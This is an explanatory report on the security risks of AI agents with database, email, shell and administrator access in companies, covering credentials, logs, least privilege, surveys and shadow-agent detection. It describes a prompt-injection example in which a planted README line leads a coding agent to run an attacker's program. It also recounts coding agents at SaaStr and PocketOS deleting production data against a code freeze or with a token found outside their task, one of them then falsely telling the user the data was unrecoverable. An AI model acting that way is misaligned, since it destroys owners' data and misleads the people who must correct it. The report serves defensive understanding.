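# Risks of AI agents with database, email, shell and administrator access inside companies

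## AI agents, credentials and logs

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and uses the results to choose the next action. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as a shell, a database query or a mail client. Companies now use agents for work ranging from writing software to answering customers. To do this work, agents query databases, read and send email, run shell commands and sometimes use administrator accounts. They often do so on production systems, the live systems that customers or staff depend on.

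The main risk is that an agent deletes, changes or discloses something it shouldn't, and that nobody who could stop it notices for some time. An attacker may cause this, but an agent can also do it by misreading a request or mistaking live data for unneeded data. The amount of damage depends largely on how the company manages accounts, passwords and logs.

### One task, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work similarly. Suppose a developer, Alice, asks such an agent to delete temporary files from the company's cloud storage.

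1. The agent program joins Alice's request to its fixed instructions and a list of available tools, and sends everything to the model as one text, the prompt.
2. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. Here it requests a shell command that lists the stored folders.
3. The agent program runs the command. The storage service answers only requests that carry a credential: a password, key or token that proves to a system that its holder may act. The command uses the key already on Alice's computer.
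4. The agent program adds the output, a list of folders, to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.
5. The model requests another command, perhaps one that deletes a folder called "exports-tmp". The cycle repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call, such as "I removed the temporary files."

Bolin notes that one request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before that closing message. Dehghantanha (2026) describes the same loop in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, and writes that it usually stops when the agent reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses. Nothing in the loop itself establishes that "exports-tmp" held temporary files.

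Agent programs can add checks. Codex, for example, can ask the user before it runs certain commands and can restrict which folders a command may change. Those restrictions cover only the shell tool that Codex supplies, so tools that a company connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

### Where an agent's authority comes from

Alice's agent used her signed-in session, so it could do anything she could. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes giving agents personal and company credentials as a pattern that quickly became common. This is convenient but tends to give the agent far too much access. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, explains in *Secure AI agent access patterns to AWS resources using Model Context Protocol* (2026) that this happens because companies give developers broad permissions,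 assuming a person will use judgment about what to delete and when.

A second arrangement is the service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. Companies have long used these for jobs such as nightly backups. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), developers commonly create long-lived credentials, write them into configuration files and attach standing permissions (access that stays valid between tasks until someone removes it). Nobody reviews them afterward. The number of machine identities makes review hard. The same work cites surveys by CyberArk, a security vendor, that put them at several dozen for every human identity in a typical company. Agents make these problems worse because they choose their actions at run time, based on inputs the developer never saw, and can pass work to other agents. If several programs share an account, the account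 name does not identify which one acted.

The company can instead give each agent its own account, preferably with credentials that expire within minutes. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) also describes identities that last for a single task or session. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which the agent never holds the credential. An intermediary holds it, checks the agent's request and performs the operation. Companies need an explicit identifier for each agent because behaviour is not a reliable way to recognise one. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that the same prompt can produce materially different actions on successive runs.

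Finally, an agent may use a key that nobody meant to give it. NIST warns that keys and tokens are often left unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs, and that an agent trying to finish its task may find abandoned ones. Most such keys work for anyone who presents them, so an agent could use one that a developer left in a file for a different purpose.

### What the target system records

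When the storage service receives the delete command, it checks that the credential is genuine and that Alice's account is allowed to delete files. Both are true, so it deletes the folder and adds an entry to its activity log, which records what each account did and when.

AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, part of the documentation for Amazon's cloud log, describes how a log entry identifies who made a request. The entry gives the type of identity, the account number and the user name. For temporary credentials, it also shows how the holder obtained them. Other fields record the time, the operation, the network address and the program that sent the request, but no field records the reason for it.

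Suppose an AI agent works through Alice's account, and a log entry shows that the account deleted the folder "exports-tmp", which held last year's invoices, at 14:02. The entry would look the same if Alice had deleted the invoices on purpose, if the agent had misjudged the folder's name, or if an attacker had planted an instruction in a file that the agent read. The entry also records which program was used, but this is little help because Alice would use the same command-line program herself. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a login-standards body, reports that systems often log an agent's actions in a way that makes them indistinguishable from the user's own.

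Companies can reduce this ambiguity. In *Understanding IAM for Managed AWS MCP Servers* (2026), AWS describes two markers for requests that pass through its tool servers. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data.) A company can use these markers to let Alice delete files but forbid her agent from deleting them. The separation fails if the agent runs the equivalent command through a shell, as Alice's did, because the request then goes straight to the storage service without a marker. AWS acknowledges this gap and recommends narrower permissions on the underlying account.

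South proposes a more general remedy, a token that names both the person who gave the authority and the agent that used it. This would establish who acted, but not why. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask for outside advice on several questions, including how an agent might convey the intent of its actions.

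### Four kinds of access

A useful way to compare kinds of access is by the worst single action each one allows, and whether anyone can undo it.

- Database access can allow an agent to delete a whole database. PostgreSQL's *DROP DATABASE* manual page, for a widely used database system, describes one command that removes the database and its files and "cannot be undone". Only the database's owner may issue it, which is a good reason not to give an agent the owner's account. Recovery depends on a backup.
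- Email access can allow an agent to send confidential material to an outsider, and the sender cannot make the recipient forget it. Deletion can be final too. Google's *Method: users.messages.delete*, a reference page for Gmail, describes a call that permanently removes a message at once, and recommends the call that moves it to the trash instead.
- Shell access lets an agent run commands on a computer. One command can delete every file that the agent's account may change, typically without a trash folder to recover them from. Here too, recovery depends on a backup.
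- Administrator access gives control over other people's accounts. Microsoft's documentation for Entra ID, its directory of company accounts, lists which roles can reset whose passwords and end their existing sign-ins. At worst an agent could lock out or take over another administrator. A remaining administrator can reverse the reset, though not whatever happened in the meantime.

Backups help only with loss. If an agent copies customer records to a public place, restoring the database does nothing for the customers.

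Shell access often gives an AI agent database, email and administrator access too, even though these are formally separate permissions. This is because other programs on the computer have to sign in to databases, mail services and cloud accounts. Their keys are usually stored in configuration files or in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to programs when it starts them. A shell command running under the same account as those programs can generally read these keys. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) calls this "ambient authority", meaning that the agent inherits the permissions available in its environment without anyone having granted them for the task.

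Goel tested the idea on an agent with five tools, built on GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model. Each of four scenarios ran ten times without protections and ten times with them. In the scenario where environment variables contained secrets, the agent behaved unsafely in all ten unprotected runs. It could reach the secrets with ordinary commands, without exploiting a software flaw. In a scenario that only required reading and writing files, it used the more powerful shell in four of ten runs. The scenarios were designed to expose weaknesses, so ten runs cannot show how often those weaknesses cause harm inside companies.

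Confining the shell to a sealed-off environment helps, but Goel describes agents that can still trigger a deployment pipeline, the automated process that tests new code and installs it on live systems. The pipeline often holds production credentials that the agent lacks, so an agent that can write a script and start the pipeline can effectively use those credentials.

### Three records of the same work

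After the invoices disappear, an investigator might turn to three different records.

The storage service keeps the activity log, and an agent with ordinary access usually cannot alter it, so the log is good evidence that a deletion happened. However, the log may be incomplete. AWS notes, for example, that its log records requests made through AWS's own tool servers only if the customer has turned on the relevant category of events.

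The agent program produces the session record, which contains the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs in order. The investigator could use it to see Alice's original request, the list of folders and the exact delete command, and to work out that the agent probably relied on the folder's name. In Codex, as Bolin describes it, the record of the model's reasoning consists of a short summary and an encrypted block, so investigators still have to infer some of the agent's reasons. Codex also replaces a long conversation with a condensed version once it approaches the limit of what the model can take in. A company that wants the whole session has to save it separately, preferably somewhere the agent cannot write, since an agent with a shell may be able to change files on its own machine. Booth and colleagues also ask industry how to make such records tamper-proof.

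The model also writes a summary, which is the agent's closing message to the user. It is the most readable of the three and quite possibly the only one Alice looks at, but the loop does not compare it with the tool calls. In this case, "I removed the temporary files" would be false even though every command had succeeded.

### Prompt injection, least privilege and detection time

Prompt injection is text in an email, web page or file that an agent reads and follows as an instruction. It works because the user's request and the material the agent retrieves are in the same prompt, and the model may not distinguish between them. Dehghantanha calls this the indirect form, as distinct from an attacker typing instructions to the agent, and gives the example of a coding assistant with web access and a shell. A user asks it to find popular software projects and set one up. The project's introductory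 file contains a line telling the AI to download and run a program from an attacker's site. If the assistant complies, the program runs with the assistant's access, even though the attacker never had a credential.

AWS lists four ways an agent could misuse a permission it validly holds. Two involve an attacker, through prompt injection or a tampered tool. The other two can happen without one, because the agent may misinterpret the request or reach a wrong conclusion, for instance that important data is unused.

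Least privilege, the rule that an account gets only the access its task needs, limits the damage whatever the cause. The company might have let Alice's agent list every folder but delete only within one set aside for temporary files. AWS suggests designing permissions on the assumption that the agent will at some point use all of them. Its systems can issue a temporary credential with an extra policy attached, which limits the agent to the permissions that both the account and the policy allow.

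Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software, whose code a reviewer can read to see which operations it performs. Booth and colleagues ask how a company should establish least privilege for an agent when it cannot fully predict the actions the agent will need. If the company grants too little access, the agent can't do its work, but granting too much defeats the purpose of the rule. Access also tends to grow because developers often add permissions along with new tools and don't remove unused ones. NIST has no finished answer yet, and in November 2026 it was still inviting comments through the page for its NCCoE project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI", for Super Intelligence, is the page's term for AI).

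Detection time is the time from an agent's first unusual action until someone who can stop it recognises the problem. Suppose the agent deletes the invoices on Monday afternoon. On Tuesday nobody opens an automatic alert about a sharp fall in stored data. On Wednesday an accountant cannot find an invoice and assumes that a colleague has moved it. On Thursday afternoon Alice reads the session record and understands what happened. The detection time is three days, because neither the alert nor the missing invoice led anyone to recognise the problem sooner. Monitoring means that people or software review agents' activity and send alerts when something looks wrong. It shortens detection time only if the alert reaches someone who understands it and can act.

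Discovering the loss sooner would not have saved Monday's folder. Protection against a single irreversible action, such as a narrower permission or a backup, has to be in place beforehand. Detection time matters most when the agent keeps acting. If Alice had scheduled the same clean-up for every night, it would have run three more times before she looked.

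## The agents companies run and the access they hold

The agent that deleted Alice's invoices was a coding agent, and she started it herself. Other agents start when an email arrives or a timer runs out, and some use accounts that belong to no employee. These differences affect how much damage an agent can do and how soon anyone is likely to notice.

Companies seldom publish details of their own agents. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use, under confidentiality agreements, and kept the companies anonymous. Most of the examples below are therefore anonymous cases or products companies can buy. Figures on how common each kind of agent is come from Baron's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), a survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance,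 an industry association.

### The main kinds of agent

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex usually run on a developer's laptop with the developer's own privileges. Half of the organisations in Baron's survey use coding agents. Anthropic is one of the few companies to publish figures on its own use. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the average number of human interventions per internal Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest internal tasks doubled. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn this off. They can also set it to start runs automatically. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists scheduled, looping and background runs among Claude Code's features, and similar automations in Codex.

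Some coding agents run in a supplier's cloud instead. GitHub's agent edits files and runs tests there, then submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. It created more than a million pull requests in its first five months, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026). Until someone accepts the request, a mistake normally affects only a copy of the code.

Cloud-operations agents help engineers respond to outages and maintain servers, and 41% of Baron's respondents have agents for infrastructure or IT operations. Several teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had tightly restricted these agents. One agent helps engineers find the cause of an incident. It can read production systems but not change them, and it produces a bug report. Another recommends a fix, which an engineer then carries out. But in a survey by Teleport (2026), a vendor of access-control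 software, 43% of respondents said that AI changed their infrastructure without human oversight at least once a month, and 7% did not know how often it happened.

Data-query agents answer questions by searching databases and documents. In Baron's survey, 52% of respondents have agents for data retrieval or research. An agent in one of the anonymous cases helps clinicians obtain insurance approval for treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, checks whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks, always in that order. These steps involve more reading than writing of data, so the greater danger is disclosure. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data.

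Office and email assistants are more likely to run without a person starting them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agent products as of the end of 2025. On six of them, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise, a company can build an agent that starts when an email arrives or a database changes and completes its task with nobody involved. Anthropic found customers using its models to watch inboxes for urgent business messages and to send meeting reminders automatically.

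Support-ticket and customer-record agents usually work inside the software where a company keeps its customer data. In HubSpot's Breeze, a typical example, the company using the agent fills in a template and chooses which tools the agent may use. Breeze agents need approval by default, but those that start automatically can work in the background without it. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop a Breeze agent during a run.

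Half of Baron's respondents have security or monitoring agents, but she asked about access for all kinds of agent together, so her results don't show what access these agents have. An agent that disables suspicious accounts needs administrator access. One that reads logs and writes reports needs less and can break very little.

Finally, there are always-on personal assistants. The best known is OpenClaw, an open-source program. These assistants keep running between requests, and a timer can prompt them at intervals to see whether anything needs doing (a "heartbeat" check). They may have the same access as a coding agent, plus any mail and chat accounts their owners connect. Canale and Soulis cite security researchers who warn that personal agents with shell and file access can leak data without the company's usual safeguards catching it.

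The table summarises the kinds. For products, it describes what the product allows, which a company can often narrow.

| Kind | Example | What starts it | How long it runs unattended | Authority it uses | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, on a laptop | Claude Code at Anthropic | A developer's request or a schedule | Usually under a minute, occasionally over 45 minutes | The developer's own account | Files, and anything the developer's commands can reach |
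| Coding, in the cloud | GitHub's coding agent | A task from a developer | Until it proposes a change | Access to the code project | A copy of the code |
| Cloud operations | Anonymous incident agent | An incident | Until an engineer reads its report | Read-only access | Bug reports |
| Data query | Anonymous insurance-approval agent | A treatment that needs approval | A fixed series of steps | Access the company sets up | Little, as it mostly reads |
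| Office and email | Agent built in Microsoft Copilot Studio | A new email or changed record | The whole task | Connections the company sets up | Whatever those connections allow |
| Support and customer records | HubSpot Breeze | A change in data or another event | The whole task, if no approval is required | Tool permissions and user roles | Customer records |
| Security | Varies widely | An alert or a schedule | Varies | From read-only to administrator | From nothing to other people's accounts |
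| Personal assistant | OpenClaw | A message or a timer | Continuously | The owner's accounts | Files and connected services |

### How common unattended running is

None of these studies directly measures what share of company agents run continuously. Their figures suggest most agents still stop for a person fairly soon, while a minority work for long periods or start without anyone present.

Pan and colleagues asked builders of deployed agents how many steps the agent takes before a person intervenes. Of the 60 who answered, 68% said ten at most, and 47% said fewer than five. Interviewed teams had set these limits deliberately, partly because an agent's plans vary from run to run. The survey ran from July to October 2025 and reached people mainly through professional networks and events about agents, so it may not represent companies in general. An agent that takes few steps may still run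 with nobody watching. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work without a user waiting for the answer, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. An agent can also do a lot of harm in a few steps. Alice's agent listed the folders in one step and deleted the wrong one in the next.

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. Such long turns are rare for one developer, but a company whose developers start 5,000 turns a day would have about five of them daily. The data cover interactive sessions, so they probably leave out most agents that start on a schedule.

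People also supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is reasonable for writing code, which can usually be corrected later, but interrupting an agent can't undo an email it has already sent.

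Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls that customers' agents made through its programming interface. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%), although mistakes in long tasks are usually harder to spot. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. Claude, Anthropic's own model, made these classifications from the traffic alone. It could not see reviews elsewhere in a customer's systems and could not always tell a real action from a test.

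Software engineering accounted for almost half of those calls. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, explains that agents do well there because programs can check code automatically and errors tend to surface quickly. A wrong change to a customer record may pass every automatic check, so the good results of unattended coding agents are weak evidence that an agent can safely edit customer records unsupervised.

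Companies may also lack the means to supervise their agents. Twelve of the 30 products in the index offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit. Twenty documented a way to pause or stop the agent, but on some business platforms users could only stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and did not test the products, so some may have undocumented controls.

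### Access granted and access used

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the software company ServiceNow, allows a rough comparison between the access an agent holds and the access it uses. The researchers gave agents 729 office tasks, such as ordering equipment or updating records, on isolated test copies of three business platforms. They compared an agent with a shell and a file system, one that used a web browser, and one with a fixed set of narrow tools, each for one operation.

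The researchers then examined every tool call that the shell agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, made during the 330 ServiceNow tasks. The agent could have run any program on its machine, but 97.3% of its calls were `curl` commands, which send web requests, and all of these went to ServiceNow's own programming interface.

In this study, the agent with 83 narrow ServiceNow tools completed 11.5% of the tasks, compared with 73.6% for the shell agent, mainly because the tools did not cover what the tasks required. An agent with a single general tool that could send any request to the platform's interface did nearly as well as the shell agent. For tasks like these, a company could replace the shell with such a general tool and lose little performance.

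This would remove the agent's access to other programs' keys and files, but it would not limit what the agent can do on the platform. With a general request tool, the agent can still delete any record that its account has permission to delete, so the account needs its own limits.

The choice of interface also affects which administrator powers an agent can use. Ten of the ServiceNow tasks involved impersonation, a feature that lets an administrator act as another user. The shell agent sent a seemingly correct request and received a success reply, but the impersonation never took effect because it depended on data stored in a browser session. The browser agent completed the impersonation in two clicks. Giving an agent an administrator's browser session may therefore grant it powers that the programming interface does not readily provide.

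Instructions are a weak substitute for such limits. When the researchers gave one agent both a shell and a browser and told it to prefer the shell for data operations, it made 82% of its calls through the browser.

These were simple tasks on one platform at a time, and a real cloud-operations agent might use a shell for many different things. A company can still use this method by listing the operations an agent performed over a month, comparing them with its permissions and removing those it never used, except those needed in rare emergencies. The comparison requires a complete record of the agent's actions. In a 2026 survey of 202 IT and security leaders, 46% said they could not easily and completely produce such a record for one agent over the previous 30 days, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*.

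### Whose identity agents use

Surveys give a broader picture of permissions, but vendors paid for the main ones. Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' access, funded Baron's survey and helped write the questions. The Cloud Security Alliance collected the 228 responses online in January 2026 and analysed them.

One question asked how an agent's identity is typically represented when it acts. Respondents could choose several answers:

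- 52% said an application or workload identity, meaning one that belongs to a piece of software.
- 43% said a shared or generic service account.
- 36% said a separate identity for the agent.
- 31% said the identity of a human user.
- 12% were unsure.

The survey answers indicate that borrowed and shared identities are common, and that many companies use several arrangements at once. They don't establish Baron's conclusion that most agents borrow an identity, because the figures are counts of organisations, not agents. A company with one agent on a shared account and fifty with their own identities would be counted once under each arrangement.

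In the same survey, 32% said they could distinguish agents' actions from people's *very* clearly. The summary describes the other 68% as organisations that "cannot clearly distinguish" them, but that group may include some that can do so reasonably well. 69% also agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever initiated it. Some of the survey's figures are inconsistent. For example, 18% reported having no agents at all, but only 15% reported having none in production, and the second figure should be at least as large as the first.

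When asked how their company decides what an agent can access, only 18% of respondents said it depends on the agent's own permissions. Another 23% said access follows the permissions of the person making the request, and 25% said it follows predefined rules or automation logic. A shared account is used by 11%, while 4% do not explicitly limit access and 16% were unsure. An agent that takes on the requester's permissions can do more for a senior administrator than for a trainee, even if both ask for the same report.

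### Confidence and least privilege

In Baron's survey, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. The survey of 202 leaders mentioned above seems to contradict this, since 94% of respondents were confident that their agents do not have excessive access, according to TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds*. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) conducted that survey for Cequence Security, which sells protection for agents and programming interfaces.

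The results probably differ because Baron's respondents judged a statement about agents in general, while EMA's judged their own companies' agents, for which some of them were presumably responsible. TechInformed also reports that the 94% combines people who were "very" and "somewhat" confident, and that all the companies had at least 1,000 employees and were either deploying or evaluating agents.

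Only 33% of the same respondents said that new agents receive just the access their task requires (least privilege). The others grant broad standing permissions, which they review periodically, rarely or never. Only 6% of respondents lacked confidence and 67% did not use least privilege, so at least 61% were confident without using it. Some of that confidence may be justified, since a company that starts with broad permissions and trims them every month might end up with suitable access. But respondents who rarely or never review permissions have little basis for judging whether their agents' access is suitable.

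### Why Teleport's correlation does not establish cause

Teleport commissioned interviews with 205 senior security and infrastructure leaders in December 2025. Organisations that gave AI systems excessive permissions had an incident rate of 76%, against 17% for those that limited AI to what each task needed. Teleport describes this as 4.5 times as many incidents, but the percentages are probably the shares of organisations that had, or strongly suspected, at least one incident. If so, organisations with excessive permissions were 4.5 times as likely to report any incident, and the number of incidents is unknown.

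The difference is probably too large to be chance, even though one group had only a small number of incidents. Across the whole sample, 59% of organisations reported or strongly suspected an incident. If the two groups together make up the sample, about 146 organisations gave excessive access and 59 did not, and about ten of those 59 had an incident.

Excess access plausibly caused some of the incidents, since an agent can't delete a database that it has no permission to delete. But there are other explanations for much of the gap.

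- An incident can change how a company describes its permissions. After an agent deletes something, investigators look at its account and find that it had more access than it needed. A company without an incident may have the same excess and never look.
- Companies that use AI more heavily may both grant more access and have more opportunities for something to go wrong. Teleport reports that access predicted incidents better than the sophistication of the AI or the maturity of the organisation did, but this does not rule out differences in how much each company used AI.
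- Careful companies may do many things well. Those that enforce least privilege may also test more thoroughly, keep agents away from production systems and train their staff, and any of these could reduce incidents.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*, Teleport's definition of AI in infrastructure included compliance automation, incident detection and communication between machines, as well as agents. So some of the incidents reported in the survey may not have involved an agent.

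The same survey also found that organisations most confident in their AI deployments had more than twice the incident rate of less confident ones. The report offers no explanation for this, according to InfoQ's *Teleport Report Finds Over-Privileged AI Systems Linked to Fourfold Rise*. Confidence itself probably doesn't cause the incidents. Heavy use of AI might well increase both, and it might equally explain the link between broad access and incidents.

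Better evidence would come from companies that narrowed their agents' permissions at different times and counted incidents the same way before and after each change. For now, the main argument for least privilege is that it limits what a mistaken agent can do. Teleport's survey is more useful as a description of current practice. In it, 70% of organisations said that AI systems get more privileged access than a person would for the same task, and 67% still used static credentials, which stay the same until someone replaces them.

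### Unapproved agents on company machines

All these surveys depend on what respondents know, and companies do not know about all their agents. Unapproved agents, which employees run without the knowledge or consent of IT or security staff, are part of what vendors call "shadow AI". In a separate Cloud Security Alliance survey, summarised in Strata's *CSA SURVEY REPORT 2026* (2026), only 21% of organisations kept a real-time inventory of their active agents.

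Employees typically install such an agent to get work done faster, often without knowing that a policy forbids it. It runs with the employee's privileges, so it may have access to the same databases, mailboxes and administrator tools. It can also create scripts and scheduled jobs that keep running after the employee stops using it.

There are only weak estimates of how common this is. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor that examined nearly 10,000 developer environments and found at least one MCP tool server in about half of them, though that figure includes approved servers. They also cite a 2025 study of 48,000 people worldwide in which 44% of employees admitted using AI against their employer's policies, but this mostly concerned chatbots, which cannot run commands on a laptop.

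Their own study, from November 2026, examines whether a company can find unapproved agents on its Windows machines. They sort the software into nine classes, including commercial coding agents, desktop applications, AI browsers, models that run locally and home-made scripts. The scripts are the hardest to find because they have no installer or product name. A working agent can be a few dozen lines of code run by the same Python program that developers use for their other work.

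Agents are hard to distinguish from ordinary developer tools by behaviour alone, because both may, for example, keep an internet connection open while running shell commands. Canale and Soulis demonstrated this with "behavioural twins", pairs of programs that act identically except that one contacts an AI service and the other contacts something else, such as a public catalogue of software packages. A rule based only on behaviour must flag both or neither.

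Their program, Agent Detector, therefore also checks which service a program contacts. They tested it on one laptop with 12 artificial agents and nine harmless programs, three of them twins, and repeated the test five times with ordinary user rights. It found all 12 agents in most runs and flagged no harmless programs. Two simpler rules based on behaviour found nine and ten of the agents, and each wrongly flagged four harmless programs, including all three twins.

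Companies should expect worse results than these. The researchers had corrected the detector after seeing earlier results from the same test, and each scan took place within seconds of an agent starting. In normal use, the detector scans once an hour. To identify many AI services, it relies on a record of recently visited internet addresses that Windows keeps for only a few minutes. If an agent opens one connection and keeps it open, the detector soon can't link it to an AI service, so an hourly scan would usually miss it. In a separate test, an agent that connected only intermittently appeared in 15 of 40 scans run at random times.

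Agent Detector missed three more agents completely. One ran for five seconds and finished before the scan. Another reached its model through an intermediary server that the detector did not recognise. The last ran inside a Linux virtual machine on the laptop, where Windows could not detect its programs or connections. Agents can go undetected in these ways without much effort or any intention to hide them, since many developers routinely use Linux virtual machines and write short scripts.

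The study measured detection under controlled conditions, not how many unapproved agents companies have. Canale and Soulis offer a simple model of how that number could grow. The model assumes that a fraction φ of the scripts and tools agents leave behind are agents, that each of these agents creates σ new scripts or tools a month, and that the company removes a fraction δ of the total each month. The total then grows exponentially if σφ is greater than δ. For example, if one in ten is an agent and each agent creates one new tool a month, the company must remove at least 10% of the total every month to stop it from growing. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, so the model cannot predict whether this is happening anywhere.

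When Agent Detector finds an agent, it shows the employee a notice with the company's policy and records that the employee accepted it, but it does not block the agent. It never reads prompts or files, which protects employees' privacy but prevents it from showing security staff what the agent has done. To find out, they would have to check the activity logs of the databases and mail systems the agent used, where its actions appear under the employee's name.

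## Production databases deleted at SaaStr and PocketOS

Even an agent that a company set up itself can destroy the company's data. In July 2025 a coding agent deleted SaaStr's live database, and in April 2026 another deleted PocketOS's. Neither case involved an attacker. Both founders had relied partly on written instructions to keep the agent from doing harm, and both published detailed accounts.

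### SaaStr's database and the code freeze

SaaStr is a community for people in the business-software industry. Its founder, Jason Lemkin, was trying out Replit, a platform where an AI agent builds and runs an app from the user's plain-language description ("vibe coding"). He spent nine days building an app around a database of business contacts.

TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reconstructs the dates from Lemkin's posts. On July 17, the eighth day, he complained that the agent kept covering up bugs with invented data and reports. Around then he declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. On the ninth day he found that the records were gone. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze and deletes entire company* reports that when he asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without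 permission during the freeze, it confirmed that it had. The agent said the lost records covered 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* later gave the same figures.

The deletion was possible because Replit apps used one database for both development and live data. SaaStr partly blames itself because its team had never considered that the two might share a database. The freeze did not prevent the deletion because it existed only as text in the conversation. Lemkin repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters, but the agent had permission to change the database throughout. SaaStr says Replit had no way to enforce a freeze.

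It is less clear why the agent ran the command. SaaStr writes that the agent "panicked" when database queries returned nothing. But the agent gave Lemkin the same explanation, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), so SaaStr's account isn't independent evidence. Researchers have since rebuilt the incident under controlled conditions to test possible causes.

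### What the agent misreported

After the deletion, the agent wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the database because it had destroyed every version. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that returned an app to an earlier checkpoint and also reversed database changes. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back, according to the software blogger Vanlightly. A news report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery, which may only mean that Replit's feature restored the data. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* wrongly describes the deletion as having happened without a rollback.

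SaaStr also accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion. The evidence for this is weaker, because the agent confirmed the deletion when Lemkin asked. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) describes invented reports and user data as part of the cover-up. But in TechTarget's chronology, Lemkin complained about these a day before he reported the deletion, and he connected them with bugs in the app.

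Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, attributed the false statement about recovery to the agent's lack of access to the right internal documentation. The agent may therefore have produced a plausible answer without any information about the rollback feature. The risk was the same as if it had lied, because a user who believed the answer might have given up on data that was still recoverable.

### Replit's changes

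Masad replied publicly on July 20 and promised to automatically separate development databases from production ones. Replit also planned to compensate Lemkin, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, and had the separation in beta testing within days. According to Replit's current documentation, *Development and production*, a published app uses a production database while the editor, where the agent works, keeps using the development one.

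This change addresses the main cause, since an agent that empties the development database no longer touches live records. Replit also gave the agent access to its documentation and added a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making any. SaaStr welcomed both but noted that a planning mode doesn't enforce a freeze.

PocketOS had customers who lost a service they depended on. The accounts of the SaaStr deletion do not describe any, and SaaStr's app was still under construction.

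### How the PocketOS agent reached production

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026, it was using the agent in Cursor, Anysphere's code editor, for a routine task in its staging environment, a test copy of the software. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which had been Anthropic's flagship model until the middle of that month, according to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026).

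The founder, Jer Crane, described the events the next day. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, they went as follows:

1. The agent met a credential mismatch in staging, meaning that a password or key was not the one the system expected.
2. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked for a deletion.
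3. It searched for a key that would let it do so and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task.
4. It used `curl` to send one request to Railway's programming interface (API). The request contained the token, the operation `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier.
5. Railway's system deleted the volume, which held the production database and its backups. Crane says this took nine seconds.

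Deleting a volume can make sense as a response to a mismatched password in a test system. Databases often store passwords alongside the data, so developers sometimes wipe a test database and start again. The serious mistake was the choice of volume. The request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, which did not show whether it belonged to staging or production.

### Why the token was within reach and so powerful

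PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains with Railway's command-line program, and had left it in a file on a developer's machine. The agent could read that file through its shell, so staging was separate from production only as long as the agent did not find and use a production key.

Crane says he did not know the token could also delete data, and that Railway did not warn him when he created it. He adds that every Railway token was "effectively root", or able to do anything, because customers could not limit a token to particular operations, environments or resources.

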